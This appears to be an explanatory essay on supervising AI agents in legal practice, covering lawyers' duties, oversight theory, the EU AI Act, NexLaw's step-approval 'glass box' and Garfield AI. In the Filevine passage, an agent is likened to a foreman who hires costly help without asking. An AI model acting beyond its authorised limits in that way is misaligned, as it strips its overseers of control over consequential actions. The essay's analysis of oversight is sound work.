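# Step-by-step approval of AI agents in legal work and professional accountability

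## AI agents, a lawyer's duties and what meaningful oversight requires

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions, using tools such as search, email or access to files. In law, agents now research questions, draft court papers and prepare them for filing, work that until recently fell to junior lawyers supervised by senior ones. Lawyers are personally responsible for what they send to clients and courts, so they need a way to supervise software that may take dozens of actions between the instruction and the finished document. One proposal, the "glass box", makes the agent's process visible and has a lawyer approve each key stage before the next begins. Some alternatives would set the agent's limits beforehand or check only the finished work. Some critics think that approval mostly shifts the blame. Evaluating these positions requires understanding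 what an agent does, what duties a lawyer has and what a supervisor needs to oversee the work.

### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a client is sued over an unpaid contract, and its lawyer thinks the limitation period (the time the law allows for suing) had already run out when the plaintiff sued. She wants a motion to dismiss, a written request that the court throw out the claim for that reason.

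With a chatbot, a lawyer asks questions and gets text back, and the software changes nothing outside the conversation. She might ask how long a plaintiff has to sue on a written contract, then paste the answer into a document, look up the cases and file the motion through the court's website herself.

A fixed automated workflow does more of the work, following steps that a programmer set in advance. It might pull the complaint from the firm's files, extract the contract date, run a stored search, fill in a template and place the draft in the lawyer's queue. If the complaint alleges that the client acknowledged the debt in an email two years ago, which in some jurisdictions restarts the limitation period, the workflow has no step for handling that and produces the same motion it would have produced without the allegation.

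An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps itself. It breaks the motion into tasks: establish the dates, find the governing statute, find recent decisions, draft, check citations, file. It queries a case-law database and opens documents in the firm's files. When the allegation about the email turns up, it can add an unplanned search for decisions on acknowledged debts. It drafts the argument, checks the citations against the database, and rewrites a paragraph that overstated the strength of a case. With the right permissions, it also logs in to the court's filing system, uploads the motion and emails the client.

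*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of AI agents: they plan, use external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each, take actions that change something outside the system, and adjust the plan in light of results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It treats independence as a matter of degree, from systems that need confirmation for every action to systems that need none. For a lawyer, the ability to change something outside the system probably matters most, because a bad draft has no effect until someone reads it, while a filed motion is already before the judge.

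Agents also fail in different ways from standalone models. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents planning, memory and tool use as remedies for the weaknesses of standalone models, especially their tendency to invent cases. An agent that looks cases up in a database is less likely to invent them, but it may search the wrong set of courts and return real cases that give an incomplete picture of the law. This error is harder to detect than an invented case, which anyone can discover by trying to look it up.

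Definitions of agents and workflows differ. Tom Martin, in his Thomson Reuters column *The AI Law Professor*, distinguishes them by human approval: a person must review and approve each step of an "agentic workflow", while a true agent acts without constant intervention. Martin, writing when OpenAI's GPT-5 was new, added that true agents did not yet exist, but that claim is now out of date. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026), by the chairman and the AI governance director of the law firm Akerman, describes systems now entering practice that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps.

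A glass box would turn an agent back into a workflow under Martin's definition. The scale that Nannini and colleagues describe fits the case better, because the software still generates the plan, the queries and the summary, even when a lawyer approves every stage.

The lawyer rules on steps, which are the units of work that the system shows for approval. One step can include many actions. For example, "Research the limitation period" might cover forty searches and twenty opened documents but appear on the screen as a paragraph and a button. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that agents no longer present discrete decision points at which a person can intervene, only streams of small actions whose individual stakes may be low. If so, a designer chooses where to interrupt the stream with approval gates, the points at which the agent must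 stop until a person accepts, changes or rejects its proposal. Those choices determine much of what the lawyer sees.

### What lawyers owe, in America and in England

Each American state regulates its own lawyers, mostly with rules based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1, on competence, requires lawyers to bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for a matter. Since 2012, a comment to the rule has extended this duty to keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

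Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers supervision of helpers who are not lawyers. In 2012, as Meyers and Adler recount, the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "Assistants" to nonlawyer "Assistance", with comments that covered technology-enabled services. Both rules require reasonable efforts to ensure that the helper's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. A lawyer is responsible for a helper's misconduct if she ordered it, or ratified it knowing the specific conduct. A partner, manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if she learned of the misconduct in time to avoid or limit the harm and did nothing.

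The text therefore already refers to knowledge and the chance to act. These give a lawyer little protection in the case of the motion, though, because she signs it. Her own duties of competence and candour to the court apply to it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to practise where they are not licensed or to help anyone else practise unlawfully. A comment to the rule lets lawyers delegate to paralegals and other helpers if they supervise the work and remain responsible for it. An agent that advised a client or filed a motion without a lawyer's review would be hard to fit within that permission, but the rule's drafters had people in mind, and its wording does not settle whether software can count as the unlicensed practitioner. Meyers and Adler argue that the whole framework fits agents poorly because the profession built its supervision rules around people and bounded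 tools, whereas an agent has no licence to lose or judgment to train.

The ABA's ethics committee addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. In a National Law Review article, *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), the legal software vendor Filevine attributes to the Opinion the "direct" point that a lawyer who cannot explain how a tool reached its output cannot meaningfully supervise it. Filevine concludes that no lawyer can competently use a black-box tool, and it recommends products that keep a step-by-step log of their reasoning. If that were the law, lawyers would almost be required to use tools that show their steps.

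The Opinion sets no such test. The committee asks lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of the particular tool's capabilities and limitations, but not to become experts in the technology. A lawyer must then verify or review the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For a court filing, this includes checking the analysis and citations and correcting errors. The committee is more relaxed about bulk work. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every remaining contract. Professional judgment must stay with the lawyer throughout. A lawyer can know what a tool does well and badly, and check its output, without being able to reconstruct how it produced a given sentence.

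So the Opinion allows a glass box but doesn't require one. Its text is equally consistent with a thorough check of the finished motion, and the sampling example counts somewhat against requiring separate approval for every piece of work. The committee was also writing about generative tools in general and gave no separate standard for software that acts. The same vendor article calls the duty to supervise under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 "absolute", which again goes further than the rules, which require "reasonable efforts".

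Solicitors in England and Wales answer to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, restates existing duties for solicitors who use AI. AI has no separate legal personality, and solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. Their Code of Conduct requires them to provide a competent service (paragraph 3.2), ensure that the people they manage are competent (3.6) and be able to justify their decisions and actions (7.2). The code for firms requires effective governance and controls (2.1) and effective supervision of client matters (4.4), and firms remain accountable for work they carry out through others (2.3).

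The duty in paragraph 7.2 comes closest to the explanation that Filevine reads into the American Opinion, but it requires the solicitor to justify her own conduct. A record of the agent's steps could help her do that, as could a note of the checks she ran on the draft. The SRA sets the standard but leaves firms to decide how to supervise an agent. It is more specific about court papers, where it expects solicitors to be sure that each case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances the argument in the document.

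Paragraph 3.5 of the solicitors' code places two duties on a solicitor who supervises others. She remains accountable for their work whatever happens, and she must also supervise it effectively, which she can fail to do.

### Accountable on paper, accountable in fact

Formal accountability means being the identifiable person who must answer for the work, and whom a client can sue or a regulator can discipline. Substantive accountability means having had enough knowledge, time and power to find a fault and prevent it. Rules of professional conduct can assign formal accountability, but substantive accountability depends on what the lawyer was shown on screen and how long they had to review it.

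The agent preparing the motion could have a flaw that Martin describes in an imagined near-miss, where the settings exclude the case law of certain jurisdictions and no one at the firm knows. The motion is due on Friday night, and that afternoon the lawyer has six other matters open. The agent reports that it has finished its research, found fourteen authorities and checked all the citations. The authorities are all real, but the search left out the state's appeal court, which held in the spring that an email acknowledging a debt restarts the limitation period. The lawyer approves the research, the outline and the draft in turn, and the motion fails.

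The lawyer is clearly formally accountable, because her name is on the motion and she clicked to approve three times. However, nothing she was shown revealed that a court was missing, and she had no time to look for it. An engineer at the vendor who knew about the setting could have changed it and prevented the fault, but the bar's disciplinary rules do not cover that engineer.

Perhaps the lawyer was free to run her own search and a careful lawyer would have done so. A disciplinary panel might well agree. But in that case the independent search is the safeguard, and her three approvals added nothing to it.

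Moral philosophers commonly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person causally contributed to it and sufficiently understood the situation. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experimental study of people overseeing drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash than participants with a meaningful choice. The finding concerns how responsible people feel and does not establish how responsible they are, but it suggests that people tend to notice when their approval changes nothing.

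Putting a human in the loop, so that the system needs a person's decision to proceed at set points, thus ensures that someone is accountable but leaves open whether their oversight works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They write that guidelines and on-screen messages keep telling users to audit, review and double-check, while the mechanisms users would need to do so are virtually absent.

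### What a supervisor needs

The most usable account of those needs is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

The first is causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither is having what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a process that ignores the person's input by default. Our lawyer can reject the draft, so she appears to have this power. She has less of it if rejecting the draft at six in the evening means missing a midnight deadline. Sterz and colleagues would still count rejection as a real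 but unattractive option, until time pressure rules it out altogether.

The next condition is epistemic access. The lawyer must know enough for the purpose, though not perfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what the result would be. She lacked this knowledge on Friday afternoon.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. They give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that an ordinary person cannot help losing focus. The oversight is then ineffective, even though no one is at fault in the usual sense.

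The last requirement is fitting intentions, which means the reviewer has to want to catch the fault. Role conflicts can weaken that intention in a law firm, though malice seldom does. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must fill a post and also police the fairness of the hiring software. A lawyer who has to review an agent's work and also get the motion out on budget faces much the same conflict. In their view, accountability can either help or hurt. It may make a reviewer more attentive, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she has a reason to agree with it.

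The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so the paper summarizes its position as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." Each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and oversight counts as "effective" if it is effective enough for its context. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) later adopted the four conditions and added advice on designing the overseer's job so that people find it motivating.

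Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, a lawyer without epistemic access is not morally responsible for a fault she missed, at least not at the moment she missed it. Her regulator will hold her accountable anyway. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for legal responsibility. It describes substantive accountability, whereas the regulator imposes formal accountability.

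An older paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, partly closes this gap. In it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote mainly about weapons, where the worry was that no human would be responsible when a machine killed someone. They argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, since a person's whole task might be, in a phrase they quote, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

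Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour has to vary with the relevant facts and with the relevant moral reasons of the people it serves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this counterfactual test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. An agent that reports that a precedent is still good law tracks that fact only if it would have reported otherwise had a higher court overruled the case, and would still have reported it as good law across a fair range of circumstances in which no court had done so. A correct answer alone does not show that the system tracks the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that had distinguished wolves from huskies without error before somebody noticed that it was responding to the snow behind the wolves.

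An agent needs to track reasons as well as facts. Baum and colleagues, who apply the scheme to agents, adopt a distinction between proximal reasons, which are closely tied to a single action (send this draft, book this meeting), and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. An agent might perfectly carry out an instruction to draft a forceful motion and still miss that the client hopes to settle with the plaintiff next month and wants nothing in the papers that would harm the talks.

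The tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement, including human operators and interfaces, so it also covers a lawyer's approval of an agent's steps. Requiring her approval for a step improves tracking if she would have refused the step had it been wrong, but makes no difference if she would have approved it either way.

The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understood what the system could do and was in a position to take responsibility. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car at the time of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Responsibility can also be traced to someone other than the driver, such as a person who tampered with the brakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check, before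 they use a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do while using it. A pilot who neglects that check can be to blame for an accident that he could no longer prevent once he was in the air.

For the lawyer, this moves the inquiry to decisions made before Friday afternoon. It now covers whether she or her firm found out which courts the agent searched before relying on it, and whether someone decided that one person could review seven matters in a day. If someone did decide that, responsibility may lie with that person. If the vendor hid the setting, it may lie with the vendor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also caution that blaming someone who lacked the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce in a tribunal. They are mainly discussing criminal responsibility, and accept that tort and strict liability require only a simpler causal link. Professional discipline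 falls somewhere between criminal responsibility and these forms of liability, and the phrase "reasonable efforts" in the Model Rules leaves room to argue about where.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a version of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. The table shows how Sterz and colleagues match this list to their own conditions, and the last column applies the list to the motion.

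| Ability under Article 14(4) | Condition it serves | In the case of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Knowing which courts the agent can search |
| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Epistemic access, self-control | Noticing that she has approved thirty steps without opening a case |
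| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Knowing whether "checked" means that a case exists or that it supports the point |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | Discarding the draft and writing the motion herself |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power, self-control | Halting the agent before it uploads anything |

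Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each step. A system could satisfy it with a stop button, good documentation and a way to undo mistakes, and the measures need only be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. The list has no real counterpart to fitting intentions, which is unsurprising in a law about products. Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because it ranges from the very concrete (a stop button) to the very vague (an understanding of limitations) and includes only one of many psychological traps, automation bias. They also note that the paragraph covers a system's output but not its input. That omission would have mattered in the Friday example, where the fault lay in what the agent had searched.

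Providers must make oversight possible. Article 26 separately requires the organisation that deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is closer to substantive accountability than anything in the professional rules described above, except perhaps the English duty to supervise effectively.

Neither article will apply to most law firms' legal work. The Act does not define "agent", and as Nannini and colleagues explain, a system's regulatory treatment depends on the domain it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. In the field of justice, Annex III treats as high-risk those systems meant to help courts, or people acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such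 as arbitration. A lawyer who prepares a motion for a client is not a judicial authority, so her agent is not high-risk under this category, even though the judge who reads the motion might use a very similar product that is. The firm can still come under the high-risk rules for other uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

Vendors partly determine where the boundary falls. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* summarises draft European Commission guidance that covers multi-purpose systems, including agentic platforms. Under the draft, providers of these systems should either exclude high-risk uses consistently in technical documentation, marketing and contracts, or meet the high-risk duties. A company that sells the same research agent to law firms and courts would have to choose between these options.

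None of this applies yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The part of the Act that includes Article 14 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, Article 14 is useful to lawyers mainly as a checklist, and for most of them that will still be true after it takes effect.

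An approval gate meets one condition on that checklist, the ability to refuse, because the agent stops and waits for the lawyer's decision. It doesn't ensure that she has the knowledge, attention and will to refuse when she should, and the record of her approval will look the same whether or not she does.

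## The case for approving every step

In *Agentic AI & Legal Ethics* (published July 2025, updated March 2026), the legal software company NexLaw presents the glass box as a way to supervise legal agents. NexLaw is worried about the unauthorised practice of law. It counts an AI as a "non-lawyer", so in its view a lawyer who hands a complex task to a "black box" and accepts the result has let a machine practise law.

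NexLaw's remedy is an agent that splits a goal into tasks small enough to review. To prepare for a witness's deposition, for example, it would summarise her past testimony, look for inconsistencies and draft questions. It waits for the lawyer's approval before moving to the next task. It also links every piece of information and every action to a source, so the lawyer can later explain and defend the work.

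NexLaw is describing a product it wants to sell, and its worked example covers what it calls "future agentic capabilities", so it has no results from the example to report. The example does show where the company would place the approvals.

### One motion, gate by gate

A lawyer tells the system to begin a motion for summary judgment on tortious interference in *Acme v. Globex*. In such a motion, a party asks the judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. Tortious interference is the wrong of deliberately disrupting someone else's contract or business dealings.

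The agent replies with a plan before drafting anything. It will identify the elements of the claim under Illinois law, search the discovery record (the documents and testimony the parties have exchanged) for evidence on each element, research controlling cases in the Seventh Circuit, and propose a structure for the motion. The lawyer reads the four-line plan and decides whether it is the right work. She becomes answerable for the plan's scope when she approves it.

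The research task already has a gap for her to catch. The Seventh Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, but tortious interference is a matter of state law, on which the Illinois Supreme Court has final authority even when the case is in federal court. A careful lawyer would add the state's courts to the task, which takes a few seconds. In the Friday example, the motion failed because of the same kind of gap.

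The agent in NexLaw's example then carries out "the first few steps" and reports the key evidence supporting the motion and the three most relevant appellate cases. The lawyer decides which points are strongest and becomes accountable for relying on them. She is also accountable for whatever the agent left out, which is harder to judge. The other side defeats a summary judgment motion by pointing to evidence of a real factual dispute, so the most important documents may be those that weaken the motion. The plan called for all the evidence related to each element, but the report presents only supporting evidence, so a lawyer who remembers the plan can ask for the rest.

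The agent writes a first draft from the points the lawyer has approved. She then strengthens the arguments and rewrites the text in her own style. At this stage she sees the whole motion and decides what it will say, and once she signs it she is answerable for all of it. NexLaw opens its article with an agent instructed to draft a motion and file it with the court, but its example ends before filing and has no approval step for it, even though filing is the only step that puts the motion before the judge.

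The example also breaks NexLaw's own rule that the agent should wait for approval between tasks. The agent goes from the elements to the evidence to the cases without stopping. Illinois treats interference with an existing contract and interference with an expected business relationship as separate claims with different elements. If the agent picks the wrong claim, it will search the entire record for evidence of the wrong elements before the lawyer can object.

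### Catching errors before they spread

Requiring approval after the first task would prevent that, and this is the best argument for the proposal. A mistake about the elements is one line long when the agent makes it. By the time there is a draft, the mistake has determined which documents the agent pulled, which cases it read and how it arranged the argument, so the draft is internally consistent. A reviewer who knows the elements can catch the mistake in a list of them, but catching it in the finished motion requires noticing that a coherent argument answers the wrong question.

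More checks do not by themselves mean fewer mistakes. Suppose a motion takes four stages, each stage independently goes wrong one time in twenty, and a reviewer catches half the errors at each stage. About 10% of motions still go out with a mistake (1 − 0.975⁴). If nobody looks until the end, about 19% of drafts contain a mistake (1 − 0.95⁴), and a single final check that catches half of the faulty drafts leaves about 9%. The case for early review therefore depends on errors being easier to spot while they are small, or on early corrections taking less work. Both seem plausible in legal work, where striking a line from a plan is far less work than rewriting a brief the night before it is due.

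Approval also establishes who authorised each action. If the agent can't write to a client, serve a document or file anything until a licensed person decides it should, no legal act rests on the software's judgment alone. The lawyer may also know things that aren't in any file, such as the client's hope of settling next month, and approving each step gives her a chance to use that knowledge.

Approving each step also creates a record that can help assign fault. Suppose again that a motion fails because the search missed a court. A log of approvals can show whether the lawyer accepted a plan that omitted the court, in which case the fault is hers, or whether the agent departed from a sound plan, in which case it is more likely the vendor's. A signature on the finished motion can't show which happened, and neither the log nor the signature shows how carefully she read what she approved.

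### "Attorney approved"

Some proposals record a lawyer's approval of the finished product instead of each step. National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) describes an "Attorney Approved" layer between an AI's output and its use. The AI drafts, a lawyer reviews and explicitly approves the draft, and the system stores the result with the lawyer's name and the date. This is partly meant to help firms reuse past work. Lawyers have long reused old briefs because a colleague had vetted them, but a firm can't safely reuse AI text if nobody can tell which documents a lawyer has checked.

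The article also argues that accountability works only when it is "frictionless" and built into the software lawyers already use. That makes sense for the record, since lawyers will skip a log that takes effort to fill in, but the review itself ought to take some effort. Colleagues who rely on the label can see who approved a memo, but not for what purpose or which of its cases that person opened, and the law may have changed since the approval.

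Mixus, whose agents take instructions by email, sells something similar. Its software holds back an output until a person signs off, and a firm can require, for example, that at least one partner approve anything that goes to a client. Mixus's chief executive, Elliot Katz, presented the product in March at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. In his demonstration, the check consisted of an associate writing back that everything looked good. CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) includes the discussion that followed, in which a participant asked how Mixus would stop reviewers from rubber-stamping, and then how it would force them to slow down. Katz answered both times that the reviewer is on record as responsible, which creates the same "social pressure" that an associate feels today.

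Katz relies on formal accountability to produce careful review. That may work, but Sterz and colleagues pointed out that accountability can also give a reviewer reasons to agree with the system.

Kapoor's *Introducing Agentic AI in Law* (August 2026) describes a looser form of approval, in which the agent chooses its own next step from those the lawyer has authorised, adapts to what it finds, and brings the lawyer in at "defined review points". Kapoor's agent could research an unexpected issue without asking, whereas NexLaw's would have to stop, at least under the company's stated rule.

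### Garfield AI

The closest regulated case is Garfield AI, an English law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. In 2025, the SRA called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. According to Legal IT Insider's *Comment*, the SRA regulated the human-led firm, not the software.

The SRA says Garfield "is not autonomous", and the system takes a step only if the client has approved it. It may not propose case law, because the SRA considers that a high-risk area for language models. Named solicitors are accountable for all of its outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The SRA also sought reassurance that the firm had processes for checking the quality of its work, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest. It said that claims would receive greater oversight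 during the launch. Garfield says it does not advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*.

Young describes Garfield's process in *Introducing Garfield AI*, an episode of his podcast, Litigating AI. A client uploads an invoice and any written contract, and the system checks whether the debt is a valid small claim and still within the limitation period. The client chooses between a polite reminder and a formal letter before action, and sees the letter before it goes out. If the debtor doesn't pay, Garfield drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim. It sends these to the court only after the client approves and pays for them, an approval step that is missing from NexLaw's example.

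The person who approves each step at Garfield is usually a builder or a consultant, though Computer Weekly notes that a claimant's lawyer can also authorise the steps. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, Young explains that the system asks the client because the facts come from the client and the arguments from the lawyer. For example, the system might tell a client that it took a company number on an invoice to be hers, and she can say at once whether that is right. Conventional code checks the £10,000 limit and the limitation period, so no language model decides those points. This division of labour is sensible because each check falls to the person or software best placed to make it. But NexLaw's argument requires a decision by a licensed person, which at Garfield has to come from the solicitor rather than the client.

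The SRA's announcement refers to "supervision and monitoring processes" but does not specify how many documents a solicitor must read. At the launch, Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output, which the paper thought would not be viable if the system became popular. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Artificial Lawyer looked the firm up in the SRA's list of solicitors and found only Young, as it reported in *Is Garfield the '1st AI-Driven Law Firm' A Big Deal?* (2025). That autumn, Young wrote that a qualified solicitor "checks each document before it is sent". He was still that solicitor, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. He said he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents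 for him to check, and would add automated checks to the human ones.

By June 2026, users had started more than 600 claims and Garfield had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. That month the firm announced its first win at trial, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Garfield had prepared the particulars of claim, the response to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. A human barrister argued the case in a three-hour hearing, and the judge awarded the full sum. The Law Gazette reported that the judgment is unpublished. This suggests that the service works commercially and that its documents can hold up against an opponent's lawyers and before a judge. To assess the approvals, we would need to know how often clients refused a step and how often Young corrected a document.

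A Channel 4 comparison hints at what a client might miss. Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared the court papers for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and her work cost £1,080, while Garfield took under ten minutes and cost £120. A supervising solicitor who didn't know which was which preferred the trainee's papers because they contained more information, and said a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would choose the AI, given the price. This was only one case, but it fits the division of labour described above. A client can easily spot an incorrect fact, but is much less likely to notice that the papers omit a fact a judge would want.

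English law does not require solicitors to approve every step their human staff take. In March 2026, the Court of Appeal held in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) that people without their own authorisation to conduct litigation may do that work under a solicitor's supervision. Pump Court Chambers' *Judgment Day* explains that the court rejected the argument that the solicitor must approve each step beforehand. Complex or high-risk matters may require prior approval of individual steps, while regular oversight can be enough for routine work. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* reports that the court's example of routine work was standard debt recovery, the only work Garfield does. The judgment concerns people, and Young maintains that his software is not a "person" under the relevant Act and so cannot conduct litigation at all. But if a solicitor need not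 approve each letter that an experienced assistant sends about an unpaid invoice, anyone who wants a stricter rule for software has to explain what makes software riskier.

The SRA has since authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which works in immigration law. It has less need for approval steps to catch invented text because it follows fixed decision pathways and does not use generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*.

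### An earlier glass box

The term "glass box" had a different meaning in AI ethics before NexLaw used it. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) observed in *Governance by Glass-Box* that it may be impossible to see how a system reaches its decisions, so they proposed placing the glass around the system and checking what goes in and what comes out.

In their method, people first translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements that a machine can verify. Each translation takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". When a bank uses AI to decide on mortgages, for example, asking customers only for information that the tax agency already holds might count as respecting their privacy, and a program can check the inputs for anything more. A fairness norm might require the bank to grant a mortgage whenever the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income,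 and a program can check whether the outputs comply. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. Nobody has to inspect the system's inner workings or approve individual decisions, because people exercised their judgment when they wrote the norms.

A law firm could write such a norm for research, under which a search counts as complete only if it covered every court whose decisions bind the judge. A program could check the agent's settings against a list of those courts for every search. On Friday afternoon, that check would have caught the missing appeal court, which went unnoticed through three approvals. But it would miss any fault that no norm covers, such as an argument that damages the client's settlement talks, which a lawyer reading the draft might catch.

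A more recent paper, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), uses the name for an inspectable layer of probabilistic reasoning that domain experts help to specify. It warns that structured, auditable traces may carry more authority within an institution than a language model's bare output, which makes mistakes in the underlying structure more serious. The same could happen with NexLaw's audit trail if a lawyer takes a link to a source as proof that the source supports the point.

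### How big is a step?

Aler Tubella and colleagues also had to decide how specific to make the norms that define their box. Norms that are too rough rule out acceptable behaviour, and overly specific ones prevent the system from adapting. Step-by-step approval has a similar problem, because a "step" has no fixed size.

Approving the findings in *Acme v. Globex* could mean approving up to 15,000 judgments about relevance, if the discovery record holds 3,000 documents and the claim has five elements. The agent also runs its searches and ranks the results before it shows the lawyer a short report. Another vendor could stop the agent after every search, or only once, when the draft is ready, and could advertise either design as human approval "at every key stage", as NexLaw does. Garfield's steps are large too. Long explains in the American Arbitration Association's interview that many language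 models work out in parallel how each part of a claim should change, and the system then passes all the changes back to the user.

A defender can reply that lawyers have always supervised at this scale. A partner reads an associate's memo and asks about whatever surprises her, without approving each search the associate ran. Young makes this comparison himself when he describes how a law firm's draft passes from a junior lawyer to a senior one and then to a partner. On this view, a step should be about the size of what a lawyer would recognise as a decision, and the number of actions it involves doesn't matter much.

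The reply is right about the number of actions. One approval can cover thousands of them if the lawyer could tell from the screen that the stage had gone wrong. A report could meet that test by listing the courts the agent searched, the kinds of documents it set aside and the strongest evidence against the motion. A line reading "research complete" would fail it even if the agent had run only ten searches. The comparison with a partner is weaker here, because she can ask the associate what he was unsure about and knows roughly, from working with him, how far to trust the answer.

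The position of the gates matters as well as their number. A gate is most useful just after a choice that could have been made differently and that later work depends on. In NexLaw's example, that point comes after the agent has settled the elements and before it opens the record. Smaller steps would expose more of these choices, but each step adds a request for approval, and reviewers have limited attention. For instance, reviewing the evidence separately for each element would turn one approval into five. NexLaw doesn't specify any of this, so a firm that buys such a system should at least ask the vendor to list everything the agent does between gates.

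## The case for limits set in advance and stops at consequential actions

A lawyer who cannot usefully review every action can decide beforehand which actions the agent may take. Meyers and Adler argue for this kind of shift because what a lawyer supervises has changed. For two years, the profession's debate about AI centred on a lawyer who asks a question and checks the answer. Now, they write, the lawyer supervises "a system of delegated decisions", including which courts to search and whether an allegation deserves more research. The e-discovery association ACEDS, in *Agentic AI Liability*, adds that a failure in one task can spread through the rest of the workflow. That danger was also the best argument for approving each step, so the dispute is over whether to meet it with more approvals or with better instructions.

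### At the helm

Filevine's article in the National Law Review contrasts a lawyer "in the loop", exhausted by checking work after the agent has done it, with one "at the helm", who directs the agent before it starts. It compares the agent to a building foreman told to pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete truck can't come until Monday, so the foreman hires a new crew at a 50% premium without asking anyone. The order was sound, but nobody had set limits on how the foreman could carry it out.

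Filevine sorts tasks by the colours of a traffic light. Green tasks are administrative, and the agent does them alone. For example, it may recognise an email from a possible client, open a folder and flag the matter for a conflicts check. Yellow tasks include research memos, medical chronologies and demand letters, which the agent drafts and a lawyer checks. The agent may never act on its own in red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations, court appearances and the choice of a strategy that could end the case. For tasks of any colour, Filevine also requires a person to click to release each email to a client, an opponent or the court.

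A firm could write such a policy quickly, and its staff would remember it, but the colours don't account for the circumstances that often create the risk. Putting a new client's email in a folder is a green task, even if the email mentions that the limitation period ends tomorrow. The yellow tier also brings back much of the checking that the lawyer was supposed to avoid. Filevine's example is a chronology drawn from 10,000 pages of medical records, in which every statement links to its source and the lawyer verifies the facts in the agent's log. The article doesn't specify how many links she has to open. The release click is more useful because it is tied to an action, and it adds the stop before filing that NexLaw's glass box example lacked.

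### Writing an agenda

Baum and colleagues give the idea a philosophical basis. Their running example is a "Secretary Agent" that manages correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, and accepting or declining meetings. If she had to approve each action, she would lose the time she hoped to save.

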